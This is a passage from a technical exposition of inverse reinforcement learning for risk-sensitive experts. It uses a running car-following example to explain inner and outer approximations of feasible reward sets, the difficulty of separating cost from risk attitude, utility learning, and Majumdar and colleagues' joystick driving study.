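An observer who keeps every doubtful distribution avoids these errors but may predict badly. For one participant in Majumdar and colleagues' experiment, the learned envelope filled almost the whole simplex (the set of all distributions), and a risk-neutral model predicted that person's behaviour better.

More data can remedy this only if it comes from situations where the unknown part of the envelope affects the expert's choice, as the lower end does in the toll road case.

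The observer can sometimes use the linear program to learn how much of the set is excess, although its inventors do not use it this way. The proof of the cut relied on a mixture of the expert's worst-case distributions that satisfies the slope condition and lies in the true envelope. If only one distribution satisfies the slope condition, it must be that mixture, so the observer knows it belongs to the envelope.

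After a gap of 0.3 on the first road, the observer knows that 0.3 is in the envelope and that no higher value is. This single point is an *inner approximation*, a set guaranteed to lie inside the true envelope, so it gives a lower bound on risk. For a gap of 0.1 on the toll road, the two approximations place the driver's risk between 0.95 and 1.01, and the true value is 0.99. When several distributions satisfy the slope condition, as on the three-outcome road, the observer cannot tell which of them belongs to the envelope, so this shortcut fails.

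### Inner and outer sets of rewards

Researchers have also developed paired inner and outer approximations for ordinary inverse reinforcement learning, where the expert is risk-neutral and the reward is unknown. In *Offline Inverse RL*, Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli (2024) study an observer with a fixed dataset, part of it from the expert and part from another policy that may try other actions. They aim to estimate the feasible set, which here contains every reward that makes the expert's policy optimal.

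The observer cannot generally learn this set, even from unlimited data of this kind. Whether a reward makes the expert optimal depends on where the other actions lead, and the data may never show some of them. Lazzati and colleagues therefore replace the feasible set with two sets that the observer can learn:

- The *sub-feasible set* contains the rewards that make the expert optimal under every transition model that agrees with the data. A transition model gives the probability that each action leads from one state to another.
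- The *super-feasible set* contains the rewards that make the expert optimal under at least one such model.

The feasible set lies between them. Lazzati and colleagues prove that no learnable sets fit it more tightly from inside and outside.

With limited data, the observer has only estimates of the transition probabilities, and these can spoil the nesting. An estimated set may contain some wrong rewards and omit some right ones. Lazzati and colleagues call an algorithm *inclusion monotonic* if, with probability at least 1 − δ,

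estimated inner set ⊆ feasible set ⊆ estimated outer set,

where δ is a small chosen probability of failure. They point out that an algorithm could satisfy this trivially by always returning the empty set and the set of all rewards. They therefore also require both estimates to come within a chosen distance of their targets once there is enough data. The halfspace method has no such requirement for its learned set, since Singh and colleagues' convergence theorem concerns only the predicted actions.

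The PIRLO algorithm achieves inclusion monotonicity through *pessimism*. It surrounds the estimated transition probabilities with a margin of error large enough to contain the true ones with high probability. The inner set includes only rewards that make the expert optimal under every model within that margin, while the outer set keeps any reward that does so under at least one.

Suppose a driver always takes the motorway, where 80 per cent of trips arrive on time, and an observer wonders whether the driver cares only about punctuality. The alternative is a side road where the observer has seen other drivers make a few trips.

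| Plausible punctuality of the side road | Verdict on the candidate reward |
|---|---|
| 40 to 75 per cent | compatible |
| 60 to 90 per cent | undecided |
| 85 to 95 per cent | incompatible |

An observer who used only the midpoint of the second range, 75 per cent, would accept the reward without knowing how doubtful it was. Lazzati and colleagues propose using this three-way verdict to check rewards that other algorithms produce.

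Computing the pessimistic sets exactly is hard, so PIRLO relaxes the problem. For the inner set, it evaluates the expert's action under the least favourable model and the alternative under the most favourable one, even if no single model could be both. For the outer set, it does the reverse. This can only shrink the inner set and enlarge the outer one, so the sets remain nested. Majumdar and colleagues made a similar trade-off when they dropped the rank condition.

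Pessimism also raises the upper bound on the number of exploratory trajectories needed. Without pessimism, this bound grows at most with the fourth power of the task's length. PIRLO's bound has an extra term that grows with the sixth power and is larger when the exploring policy rarely takes some of the expert's steps. Because these are only upper bounds, the true difference in data needed may be smaller.

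The inner set is of limited use if all the data comes from an expert who never varies their actions. An untried action might lead to the same state as the expert's, so every reward in the set must give the expert's action at least as high an immediate reward as any alternative. This excludes rewards under which the expert gives up something now for a later benefit, so the inference comes close to copying the expert. Data on the alternatives can remove this restriction. When the observer is inferring constraints rather than rewards, an inner approximation of safe behaviour can be what is needed.

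### From membership to degrees of fit

One expert action can greatly change a set with a sharp boundary. Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli (2025) use this in *Reward Compatibility* to prove that the feasible set is impractical to learn in large problems. In their construction, one expert always chooses the first of two actions, and another does so in every state except one. The candidate rewards depend only on the action. Any non-negative reward for the first action explains the first expert, but only a reward of zero explains the second. An observer who has not seen the expert act in that state cannot tell which set is right. In the worst case, the observer therefore needs at least as many samples of the expert's actions as there are states, even if the rewards and transitions are linear in known features.

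An alternative to checking whether a reward belongs to the feasible set is to measure how badly it fits by the expert's shortfall, which is the difference between the best total achievable under that reward and what the expert achieves. Suppose an expert eats a muffin when cake is also available. One reward gives the muffin 0.99 and the cake 1, and another gives the muffin 0 and the cake 1. Neither belongs to the feasible set, but the shortfalls are 0.01 and 1, so the first explains the expert's choice much better.

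The observer then accepts every reward whose shortfall is below a threshold. Suppose the observer can estimate all shortfalls to within ε and wants the rewards whose true shortfall is at most Δ.

- Accepting estimates up to Δ + ε includes all of these rewards, and none with a true shortfall above Δ + 2ε.
- Accepting estimates up to Δ − ε includes only these rewards, and every one with a true shortfall of at most Δ − 2ε.

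The first choice gives an outer approximation and the second an inner one, and both limit the error. With linear features, the amount of data needed depends on the number of features instead of the number of states.

### Allowing for imperfect experts

The observer can also use this measure to allow for mistakes by the expert. The observer sets a limit on how far the expert may fall short of optimal, then keeps every cost function under which the expert stays within that limit.

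This would have kept the driver's true envelope in the set after the mistaken gap of 0.2. If b is the highest braking probability in an envelope and is below 0.5, the best gap is b, and a gap of 0.2 falls short of optimal by (0.2 − b)². With an allowance of 0.01, the observer keeps values of b up to 0.3, which includes the driver's. An allowance of 0.0025 keeps values only up to 0.25 and excludes the driver's again, while an allowance of 0.04 keeps values up to 0.4 and makes the set larger than necessary.

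*Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) develops this idea for rewards and several imperfect demonstrators. Each demonstrator has a declared allowance, and the observer keeps only the rewards that satisfy every allowance, so adding a demonstrator can never enlarge the set. The true rewards remain in the set as long as every allowance is large enough.

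They also give a condition under which a new demonstrator is certain to shrink the set of possible rewards. They scale each reward so that its values over all state-action pairs sum to one. Suppose the earlier demonstrators visited n of these pairs, and the newcomer spends a share α of the time elsewhere. A reward of 1/n on each visited pair and zero on the rest fits all the earlier demonstrators perfectly, but the newcomer falls short by α/n under it. If the newcomer's allowance is smaller than that, the observer can reject this reward. A demonstrator who does something new is therefore informative if the observer trusts them enough.

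Kim and colleagues tested this in a grid world with 20 portals, where each demonstrator knew how to use only one. They measured how far the truly optimal policy fell short under the learned reward. As the number of demonstrators rose from one to 20, this shortfall decreased from 0.389 to 0.043. A maximum-entropy method, which fits one reward to all the data, barely improved, from 0.564 to 0.550. None of the demonstrators was close to optimal, so the improvement came from combining what they knew.

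For decisions over several steps, Singh and colleagues handle mistakes differently, by assuming that the expert is only more likely to choose lower-risk actions. A single mistake then has little effect, but they acknowledge that the method no longer provides the outer approximation.

Declared allowances preserve the guarantee only if they are large enough, and an observer rarely knows how imperfect an expert is. Kim and colleagues suggest starting with generous allowances and reducing them while checking how well the learned reward performs on separate data. This may well improve predictions, but good performance does not show that the true reward is still in the set.

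## Why cost and risk attitude are hard to tell apart

An observer can predict the driver's gap on two roads and still not know how much the driver dislikes near-collisions. Dropping the rank condition causes some of this uncertainty, but a method that kept the condition would still leave some, because drivers with different costs can behave identically.

### Three drivers, one gap

As before, falling behind has the weight c₁ and a near-collision the weight c₂. Let q be the highest braking probability in the driver's envelope, which is the one that matters as long as braking is the costlier outcome. The slope condition for a gap u then becomes

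u / (1 − u) = (c₂ / c₁) × q / (1 − q).

A gap of 0.3 makes the left side 3/7. The observer can work out the product on the right from this, but not its two factors separately. A driver who cares more about near-collisions and expects less braking can therefore leave the same gap as a driver who cares less about them and expects more braking.

| Driver | c₁ | c₂ | q | Gap on the first road | Gap if both costs are certain |
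|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.30 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Careful | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.10 | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| Hurried | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.63 | 0.3 | 0.2 |

Watching these drivers on more roads of the same kind does not help the observer tell them apart. If the leader brakes more gently and this halves the near-collision feature, the right side of the equation halves for all three drivers, and they all leave a gap of about 0.18. The observer can predict this gap without knowing which of them is driving.

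An observer can separate cost from risk attitude by watching decisions that involve no chance. Suppose the leader is certain to brake once and then drive on, and the driver has to hold one gap throughout. The driver incurs both costs and so minimises c₁u² + c₂(1 − u)², which makes the best gap c₂/(c₁ + c₂). The probabilities don't affect this choice, because a certain cost has the same expected value under every distribution in an envelope. The observer can infer the weights from such decisions, then infer q from the gap of 0.3 on the uncertain road. This is why Majumdar and colleagues could learn the costs first in their driving experiments.

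Even when the leader is certain to brake, the observer can learn about the weights only if the drivers face a trade-off. If a wider gap had no drawback, all three drivers would leave the widest gap available, whatever their weights.

### Rewards that lead to the same behaviour

Skalse and Abate work out how much ambiguity remains in general for experts who act over many steps and care only about the average total reward. They identify three changes to a reward that do not affect how it ranks policies:

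- Positive scaling multiplies every reward by the same positive number.
- Potential shaping adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from state s to state s′. Here γ is the discount factor, and Φ is any function that gives each state a number. If Φ is the same everywhere, this adds a constant to every reward.
- Redistribution moves reward between the possible results of an action without changing the action's average reward.

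If a commute has a discount factor of 0.9, and Φ is 10 at the halfway point and 0 elsewhere, shaping adds 9 to the driver's reward on reaching the halfway point and subtracts 10 on leaving it. The subtraction comes one step later, so discounting reduces it to 9, and the two cancel. In general, shaping changes the total reward by −Φ of the starting state, whichever route the driver takes.

Two rewards rank all policies in the same order if and only if some combination of these changes turns one into the other. Two rewards can also share the same best policies but rank the rest differently, so an observer who knows only the best policies can't narrow down the reward as far as one who knows the full ranking.

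Redistribution leaves the expert's behaviour unchanged only if the expert is risk-neutral. Suppose an action leads to a clear road or a queue with equal probability. Adding 10 to the reward for the clear road and subtracting 10 from the reward for the queue does not change the average, but an expert who fears bad outcomes would start to avoid the action. Shaping, by contrast, changes the total reward by the same amount on every path. Coherent risk measures are translation invariant, so an expert who applies one to the total behaves the same with or without shaping, as a risk-neutral expert does.

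An expert who makes mistakes can be more informative than a perfect one. A perfect expert's behaviour shows only which actions are best, but if an expert errs at random, and less often when the error is worse, the error rates also show how much worse the other actions are. Skalse and Abate prove that an observer who knows this expert's exact action probabilities, and how they depend on the reward, can recover the reward up to shaping and redistribution, which is enough to rank every policy.

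The ranking of policies is reliable only in the environment where the observer learned it. Skalse and Abate measure the difference between two rewards on a scale from 0, when they rank all policies the same way, to 1, when they rank them in opposite order. If the transition probabilities or the discount factor change even slightly, some pairs of rewards that fitted the expert's behaviour differ by 1.

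Suppose we redistribute the reward by adding 1,000 for the clear road and subtracting 1,000 for the queue. When the two outcomes are equally likely, the average reward stays the same. If the probability of a clear road rises to 0.51, the change adds 20 on average, which could outweigh everything the driver actually cares about.

This worst case requires rewards with huge terms that happen to cancel in the first environment. A fixed list of features with weights that sum to one greatly limits such terms, but the example of the three drivers shows that it doesn't remove the ambiguity.

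### Mistaking caution for dislike

These results assume that the observer has the right behavioural model. Skalse and Abate also study *misspecification*, in which that model is wrong.

An observer who assumes the expert makes random mistakes can misjudge how error-prone the expert is and still rank all policies correctly, because this error affects only the scale of the inferred reward. If the observer needs to identify only the best policies, it is enough that the expert takes every action sometimes and the best actions most often. In contrast, Skalse and Abate prove that a model that assumes perfect optimality is not robust to any misspecification.

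Errors about the environment are more serious. If the observer is even slightly wrong about the transition probabilities or the discount factor, the inferred reward may not be within 0.5 of the true one on the same scale, and Skalse and Abate consider 0.5 a very large distance.

Ignoring an expert's risk aversion is effectively an error about the transition probabilities. An expert who minimises a coherent risk measure acts as if bad outcomes were more likely than they are. An observer who assumes risk neutrality and uses the true probabilities is therefore using the wrong ones to explain that expert's behaviour.

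Suppose the leader brakes one time in five, and the balanced driver knows this but chooses a gap as if the probability were 0.3. An observer who puts q = 0.2 into the equation for a gap of 0.3 gets c₂/c₁ = 12/7, and concludes that near-collisions matter about 1.7 times as much to the driver as falling behind. The observer therefore predicts a gap of 0.63 when both costs are certain, but the driver leaves 0.5. The prediction is too high because the observer mistook the driver's caution for a stronger dislike of near-collisions.

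Worst-case theorems give little information about how large the errors usually are. Skalse and Abate cite an empirical study by Chan and others (2021), in which wrong models of behaviour led to large errors in the inferred reward, but the errors shrank as the models improved. Skalse and Abate also prove that tiny errors in the observed policy can badly distort the reward, but their proof relies on rewards very close to zero, which they expect to be rare.

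### Preferences and planning

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) argue in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that behaviour alone cannot determine both a person's reward and the model of how they act on it. This would be a problem for an observer who tries to avoid misspecification by learning both from the same behaviour. They call whatever turns a person's reward into actions the *planner*. It includes all of the person's biases and limitations, and therefore their attitude to risk. A planner and a reward together explain a person if the planner, given that reward, produces exactly the person's policy.

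Any reward can pass this test, because there is always a planner that ignores the reward and produces the observed policy regardless. Even an observer who knows the policy perfectly cannot rule out these explanations:

- The person wants nothing and acts out of fixed habit.
- The person receives a reward for whatever they happen to do, and always seeks the highest immediate reward.
- The person receives a penalty for whatever they happen to do, and always seeks the lowest immediate reward.

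Every sensible explanation also has an opposite that fits the behaviour equally well. If a driver's behaviour fits someone who wants to avoid collisions and plans well, it also fits someone who wants collisions and plans in exactly the wrong way.

Scientists often deal with such ambiguity by preferring the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the planner and the reward, and argue that this does not help:

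1. Anyone who has an explanation can compute the policy by running the planner on the reward. No explanation can therefore be much simpler than the policy itself.
2. A program for the habit explanation needs only the policy and a few extra lines, so this explanation is about as simple as possible.
3. Turning an explanation into its mirror image takes only two minus signs, so the two are almost equally simple.

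They also conjecture that the explanation people would accept as correct is more complex than the habit explanation. It would have to specify, for instance, how strongly an irrelevant number affects what a person will pay for chocolate and for wine. This conjecture is the least certain part of the argument. The comparison of program lengths also assumes a "reasonable" programming language, which nobody has precisely defined. But even if the conjecture were false, the opposite of the correct explanation would remain a problem, because it would still be about as simple as the correct one.

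Armstrong and Mindermann still see hope for the task. They observe that people constantly judge what others want and where others go wrong, and that these judgements often agree. People must therefore share assumptions that they did not get from observing behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann call these *normative assumptions* and propose giving the learner a minimal set of them.

They also see promise in starting with a planner that errs only at random and then adjusting it to fit the data. Shah and others tried to learn the planner from data in 2019 but, according to Skalse and Abate, concluded that the approach had significant practical problems.

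The coherent risk model is itself a normative assumption. Monotonicity, for example, rules out the mirror-image driver, who would prefer an action that costs more under every disturbance. But all three drivers in the table satisfy the axioms, so the observer needs a further assumption to tell them apart.

Suppose again that the leader brakes one time in five, and the observer assumes the driver guards against at least this probability. Then q is at least 0.2, and a gap of 0.3 implies that c₂/c₁ is at most 12/7. This excludes the careful driver, whose ratio is 4. The assumption would be false for an overconfident driver, and the observer cannot check it by watching the driver on this road.

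### A reward for the task and a utility for the risk

Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Learning Utilities from Demonstrations in Markov Decision Processes*, use separate functions for the two unknowns. A reward r describes the task, and a utility U describes the attitude to risk. Over a task of H steps, the expert chooses the policy that maximises

E[U(r₁ + r₂ + … + r_H)].

Each step's reward lies between 0 and 1. The utility U rises with the total reward over H steps, and Lazzati and Metelli set U(0) = 0 and U(H) = H to fix its scale. If U is a straight line, the expert is risk-neutral. If it flattens as the total grows, the expert avoids risk, and if it steepens, the expert seeks it. Like other expected utility models, this one can describe gamblers but not the aversion to unknown probabilities seen in Ellsberg's choices.

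An expert of this kind may take past rewards into account. Lazzati and Metelli give the example of a choice between a certain €50 and a gamble that pays either €150 or nothing. They expect most people to take the €50 if they have earned nothing so far, and to gamble if they have already earned €1,000. A square-root utility produces this pattern if, say, the gamble pays out 40 per cent of the time:

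| Already earned | Utility of the certain €50 | Expected utility of the gamble |
|---|---|---|
| €0 | 7.07 | 4.90 |
| €1,000 | 32.40 | 32.54 |

The €1,000 would not change the choice of an expert who applies a coherent risk measure afresh to each decision, because translation invariance means that it improves both options equally.

Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning assumes that the expert's action depends only on the current state. Lazzati and Metelli construct a four-step task in which the best policy of this kind falls short of the optimum by 0.5, on a utility scale from 0 to 4. The state could include the money earned so far, but the number of possible totals can grow exponentially with the number of steps. An observer who does not know the reward could not compute these totals and would have to include the whole history instead.

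When outcomes are certain, the utility has no effect on the expert's choices, because an expert with any increasing utility picks the highest total reward. As in the driving example, such choices can therefore reveal the reward but not the attitude to risk.

The model leads to three learning problems: inferring U when r is known, inferring r when U is known, and inferring both. If U is known and linear, inferring r is ordinary inverse reinforcement learning. Lazzati and Metelli solve the first problem. They call the joint problem the most interesting and challenging, and leave it to future work.

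Cost and risk attitude are hard to infer together because different combinations of them can explain the same choice. Suppose that, over two steps, an expert can take a safe option or a gamble with an even chance of a total reward of 0 or 2, and takes the safe option. The expert could be risk-neutral, with the safe option worth 1.1. The expert could also be cautious, with the utility U(x) = √(2x) and the safe option worth only 0.6, since U(0.6) is also about 1.1. The gamble has an expected utility of 1 in both cases. A choice between the safe option and a certain reward of 0.8 would separate the two experts, because only the risk-neutral one would still take the safe option.

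### What one environment leaves open

Ambiguity remains even if the observer knows the reward. Let the safe option be worth exactly 1. The expert's choice then shows that U(1) is at least 1, but it could be anything from there up to 2. Lazzati and Metelli prove that this kind of ambiguity can spoil each of the main uses of an inferred utility. The safe option and the gamble illustrate all of them:

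| Use | Two utilities that fit | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting a choice when the gamble pays 2 with probability 0.7 | U(1) = 1.2 or 1.6 | The expert gambles under the lower value and plays safe under the higher |
| Predicting a choice when the safe option pays only 0.5 | U(0.5) = 0.8 or 1.2 | The expert gambles under the lower value and plays safe under the higher |
| Imitating the expert | U(1) = 1.01 or 1.99 | Taking the gamble loses 0.01 under the lower value and 0.99 under the higher |
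| Assessing how much the expert values the safe option | U(1) = 1.01 or 1.99 | The two values differ by 0.98 |

In their constructions, a policy that is almost optimal under one compatible utility falls short of optimal by at least 1 under another. They note that an observer who only wants to imitate the expert can avoid this problem by copying the policy directly.

Demonstrations from more environments narrow the possibilities. In the example, the observer could vary the probability of winning the gamble. If the expert switches from the safe option to the gamble at a probability of 0.6, then U(1) must be 2 × 0.6 = 1.2. Repeating this with other safe rewards would trace the whole curve.

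Lazzati and Metelli prove that the expert's optimal policies in every possible environment identify U uniquely, given at least three states, two actions and two steps. No observer will have that much data, so the result shows only that a sufficient variety of environments can remove the ambiguity in principle.

### Finding the utilities that fit

Lazzati and Metelli provide two algorithms for limited data. One of them, CATY-UL, checks a given utility U with the same shortfall test used for rewards. It estimates the expert's expected utility from the totals the expert reached, and the best achievable expected utility from sampled transitions. It accepts U if the expert's shortfalls, summed over all the environments, are at most a chosen limit Δ.

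Rounding the rewards to a grid keeps the number of possible totals manageable. The algorithm classifies a utility correctly with high probability unless its total shortfall is within ε of the limit. The number of demonstrations needed for this guarantee grows roughly with 1/ε² for a single candidate and 1/ε⁴ for a whole class of candidates. Halving ε therefore requires about four times as many demonstrations for a single candidate and sixteen times as many for a class.

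TRACTOR-UL looks for one utility that fits. It starts with a guess, computes the best policy under that guess, and compares the totals this policy reaches with the expert's. It raises the utility of totals that the expert reaches more often and lowers the utility of those the policy reaches more often. It then restores the utility's required shape and repeats. It returns the average of the utilities from all rounds.

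Suppose the algorithm starts with U(1) = 0.8 in the safe-option example. The gamble then looks best, but the expert always ends with a total of 1, so the algorithm raises U(1). A step size of 0.3 takes it to 1.1, and 0.5 takes it to 1.3. Both values explain the expert's choice, so later rounds change nothing. Which compatible utility the observer ends up with depends on the initial guess and the step size.

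To test the model, Lazzati and Metelli asked 15 members of their laboratory what they would do in a five-step task with monetary rewards. The questions varied the state, the step and the amount already earned. Ten participants' answers depended on the amount already earned.

This is evidence against models in which past rewards don't matter. It is weaker evidence for the utility model in particular, because people who judge gains and losses from a shifting reference point, as in prospect theory, might also respond to earlier winnings. Participants may also infer that the amount earned should matter because the questions vary it.

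TRACTOR-UL converged fastest on the participants' answers when the step size was large, and a step size of 100 worked best for one participant. Lazzati and Metelli attribute this partly to how many utilities fit answers about a single task. In simulations with several environments, fewer utilities fitted, and the best step size could be much smaller.

### Inferring a distribution of rewards

Wu and colleagues, who infer a whole distribution of rewards, present their method as a way to recover "both reward distributions and distribution-aware policies".

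Many methods look for a reward under which the expert's average total reward is at least as high as that of other policies. Wu and colleagues instead compare whole distributions of total reward. They look for rewards under which the expert is at least as likely as the learner to exceed any given total, a relationship called *first-order stochastic dominance*. The method penalises a candidate reward distribution for violating this condition and for departing from a prior distribution that the observer chooses. It alternates between improving the reward distribution and improving a policy under a fixed risk measure.

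In one test, a cautious simulated agent could walk to either of two goals on a 25-cell grid. One goal had a reliable reward, and the other a random reward with a mean of 1 and a variance of 1. The agent chose the reliable goal in nine of ten demonstrations. The method identified both goals as rewarding and detected the variance at the random one. A Bayesian method that matched only averages did not detect the variance.

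The demonstrations contained states and actions but no rewards. The method could therefore infer the variance only by combining the agent's avoidance of the random goal with assumptions about how cautious the agent was and what form the reward took.

Suppose an agent judges a normally distributed reward, with mean m and standard deviation s, by the average of its worst 5 per cent of outcomes. This average is m − 2.06s, so the random goal, with a mean and standard deviation of 1, is worth −1.06 to the agent. In a single choice, the agent would treat a certain reward of −1.06 the same way. A less cautious agent, who averaged the worst half of outcomes, would value the goal at m − 0.80s. With the same mean, this agent would also value the goal at about −1.06 if the standard deviation were about 2.6. An observer who assumed the wrong level of caution would therefore infer the wrong variance.

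An experiment with mice offers a more independent test. Wu and colleagues inferred rewards from 159 sequences of spontaneous behaviour and compared them with recordings of dopamine, a brain chemical that carries reward-related signals. The average inferred rewards correlated with dopamine levels at about 0.3. The inferred distributions also resembled the dopamine distributions more closely than the Bayesian method's did. Part of this resemblance may come from the observer's assumptions, because Wu and colleagues chose a family of skewed distributions based on earlier findings that dopamine signals are skewed.

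Wu and colleagues also tested simulated robots that occasionally received heavy penalties. A running robot scored 3,469 after learning from ten demonstrations, compared with 3,540 for the expert and 2,828 for a method that copied the expert's actions. But they had trained the experts to optimise CVaR, which was also the method's default risk measure. They report that other risk measures work as well, if they are not too far from the expert's attitude to risk.

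In their conclusion, Wu and colleagues claim only to recover a reward distribution compatible with the demonstrations under their assumptions, not the one true reward. They leave learning the risk measure to future work.

### Choosing despite the ambiguity

An observer who cannot remove the ambiguity can still work out how much it matters for a particular purpose. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, object that most methods pick an arbitrary reward from the feasible set and act as if it were the true one. They propose the choice x that does best under the least favourable reward:

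minimise over x the maximum of loss(r, x) over all r in the feasible set.

The resulting worst-case loss measures how inadequate the evidence is for that purpose.

Suppose a robot has to set the gap for the balanced, careful or hurried driver without knowing which one is in the car. On the first road, all three want a gap of 0.3, so not knowing the driver does no harm. If both costs are certain, a gap of u is worse than the driver's optimum by (u − c₂)². A robot that assumed the driver was careful and chose 0.8 would lose 0.36 if the driver were the hurried one. A gap of 0.5 limits the loss to 0.09.

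If the robot learns that the balanced driver is not in the car, it should still choose a gap of 0.5, even though neither of the other drivers wants it. Similarly, Lazzati and Metelli show that when the observer has to choose a reward, the most robust one may lie outside the feasible set.

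## Decisions over several steps and the driving experiments

So far, the driver has chosen one gap and then waited to see what the leader did. On a real road, the driver then closes up or drops back, and the leader soon acts again. A careful driver has plans for everything the leader might do. The leader does only one of these things, so an observer never sees most of the plans.

The missing parts matter because a cut requires a cost for every disturbance. When the driver chose a single gap, the observer could compute all of these costs, since the gap was the same whatever the leader did. If the driver can react, the cost when the leader brakes also depends on how the driver would have responded.

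### Preparing and reacting

Majumdar and colleagues assume that the leader picks a new manoeuvre at regular intervals and keeps to it until the next pick. In the *prepare* phase, just before a pick, the driver moves to a position from which any of the manoeuvres would be manageable. In the *react* phase, just after it, the driver knows the manoeuvre and responds. The driver minimises

cost of preparing + ρ(cost of reacting).

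The cost of preparing stays outside the risk measure ρ because it is certain.

The driver in this model looks ahead to one pick only, so no uncertainty remains once the leader has picked. Majumdar and colleagues defend this by citing evidence that people plan only a short way ahead when outcomes are uncertain. The assumption also makes inference possible. Attitude to risk cannot affect a reaction when nothing is uncertain, so reactions reveal the costs, as the choices between certain costs did for the three drivers. The method then has four steps:

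1. Split each demonstration into its prepare and react phases.
2. Infer the cost weights from the reactions.
3. For each manoeuvre that the leader did not pick, compute the reaction with the lowest cost.
4. Solve a linear program built from the KKT conditions of the whole plan, and cut the envelope as in the single-step method.

A small change to the driving example shows this. Suppose the driver sets a gap u, sees whether the leader brakes, and then changes the gap by v, at an effort cost of v². The total cost is (u + v)² + v² if the leader drives on and (1 − u − v)² + v² if it brakes. In both cases, the best reaction moves the gap halfway to its ideal value and halves the cost of not reacting. The driver whose envelope runs from 0.1 to 0.3 therefore still starts with a gap of 0.3.

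Suppose the leader drives on and the driver closes the gap to 0.15. An observer who has learned the weights from earlier reactions can compute that the driver would have widened the gap to 0.65 if the leader had braked. The two costs are 0.045 and 0.245, the slope condition gives a braking probability of 0.3, and the cut is q ≤ 0.3, as before. An observer who assumed that the driver would have closed the gap to 0.15 in either case would get q ≤ 0.15 and remove most of the true envelope.

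The containment guarantee therefore also depends on computing the unobserved reactions correctly. Majumdar and colleagues note that the observer could skip the second step and use product variables, because the KKT conditions are linear in the products and the weights, but they did not do this in their experiment.

Lazzati and Metelli describe the prepare-react model as less expressive than a Markov decision process. For example, the driver's actions cannot change how likely the leader is to make each manoeuvre, although a real leader might brake because someone is following too closely.

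### The joystick study

Majumdar and colleagues tested the method on ten people, who used a joystick to follow an erratic car on a screen. Every two seconds, the lead car took one of five speed settings at random: its normal speed, faster, slower, or a drift to either side. The normal speed had a probability of 0.65, while speeding up and slowing down had probabilities of 0.025 each. Participants knew the five settings but not the probabilities. One bar counted down to the next setting, and another showed a score that rose as the participant got closer to the lead car. Passing the lead car brought "significant penalties".

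After two minutes of learning the controls and one minute of practice with the erratic leader, each participant drove for two more minutes. Majumdar and colleagues fitted the model to one of these minutes and tested it on the other. They set the prepare phase to start 0.3 seconds before each pick, which roughly matched participants' behaviour. The cost had four features: sideways distance, abrupt joystick movements, being behind the leader and being ahead of it.

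The participants drove differently. One dropped well back just before each pick and closed up afterwards, while another stayed close throughout. The learned envelopes matched these styles. The cautious participant's envelope consisted almost entirely of distributions with a high probability of the leader slowing down, while the other's contained only distributions in which this was very unlikely.

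Majumdar and colleagues compared their risk-sensitive model with a risk-neutral one that used the true probabilities. The risk-sensitive model predicted the distance to the leader better for eight of the ten participants. If the two models were equally good, one of them would predict better for at least eight of the ten about 11 per cent of the time. The table gives the prediction errors for some participants, and lower values are better.

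| Participant | Risk-sensitive model | Risk-neutral model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (very cautious) | 6.7 | 9.1 |
| 8 (close to risk-neutral) | 3.9 | 3.4 |
| 9 | 11.6 | 5.6 |
| 10 | 3.9 | 5.7 |
| Average of all ten | 5.85 | 5.96 |

The result for Participant 9 almost cancels out the gains for the other nine. The envelope learned for this participant filled nearly the whole simplex, so the model predicted the behaviour of someone who always prepares for the worst. Majumdar and colleagues suggest that more training data might have helped.

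The countdown may also have affected the results. Majumdar and colleagues expect that without it, cautious participants might keep a large, constant distance instead of dropping back before each pick. The model would then have less evidence of caution, since it infers caution from how people prepare for an event whose timing they know.

### Looking past the next manoeuvre

A driver who looks two picks ahead is already preparing for the next manoeuvre while reacting to the last one. The driver's reactions then depend on their attitude to risk, so the observer can no longer infer the costs from the reactions alone. The observer would need the envelope to compute the reactions that never happened, but the envelope is what the observer is trying to find. Singh and colleagues show that the KKT conditions become nonlinear in the unobserved parts of the plan and consider the resulting problem intractable.

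They also had to decide how a driver assesses risk over several picks. Their answer is a *dynamic risk measure*, which applies a one-step coherent measure repeatedly, starting from the end. For two picks, it has the form

ρ₀(C₀ + ρ₁(C₁)),

where C₀ and C₁ are the costs of the two stages. The inner measure ρ₁ gives the risk of the second stage separately for each manoeuvre the leader might pick in the first. The outer measure ρ₀ then treats these risks as costs. Both use the same envelope.

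A driver that takes the worst case only once, over a single unknown probability of braking, may make plans and not keep to them. Suppose the leader may brake in each of two rounds, the envelope for the probability of braking runs from 0.1 to 0.3, and the driver incurs a cost of 1 if the leader brakes in exactly one round. If the leader brakes in the first round, the driver can either accept a certain cost of 0.85 or continue and incur the cost of 1 if the leader doesn't brake again.

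| Plan if the leader brakes first | Risk with one probability for both rounds | Nested risk |
|---|---|---|
| Continue | 0.42 | 0.48 |
| Pay 0.85 | 0.465 | 0.465 |

A driver who uses one probability for both rounds plans to continue. But once the leader has braked, the worst case for continuing is a probability of only 0.1 that it brakes again. This gives a risk of 0.9, so the driver accepts the 0.85 after all. The nested measure avoids this reversal because it already includes the 0.9 during planning. However, it is more pessimistic, because it evaluates the plan to continue using a braking probability of 0.3 in the first round and then either 0.1 or 0.3 in the second, whichever is worse.

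### Fitting limits and weights by likelihood

Singh and colleagues give up cutting and fit an envelope of a chosen shape instead. They fix a list of directions a₁, …, a_M and let the envelope contain every distribution v that satisfies

a_j · v ≤ b_j − r_j for every j.

Here b_j is the highest value that a_j · v can take for any distribution. An *offset* r_j of zero therefore removes nothing, and raising it moves one side of the envelope inwards. In Singh and colleagues' experiment, the directions set a lower and an upper limit on the probability of each manoeuvre. The driver in the running example has limits of 0.1 and 0.3 on braking. The observer cannot use these limits to express a belief such as "braking is always more likely than accelerating", but could add a direction for it. Singh and colleagues call the approach semi-parametric because the observer fits a fixed list of numbers but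 can represent any flat-sided envelope with enough directions.

To make the fit computable, the fitted model also restricts the driver to a short list of courses, each a complete sequence of steering and acceleration for one stage. The list comes from grouping similar stretches of the participant's own driving. The driver commits to a course for the whole stage at its start, before the leader's next pick. The fitted model therefore drops the "react" phase, and the driver can respond to a manoeuvre only when the next stage begins.

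The probability of a course is proportional to

exp(−β × risk of the course),

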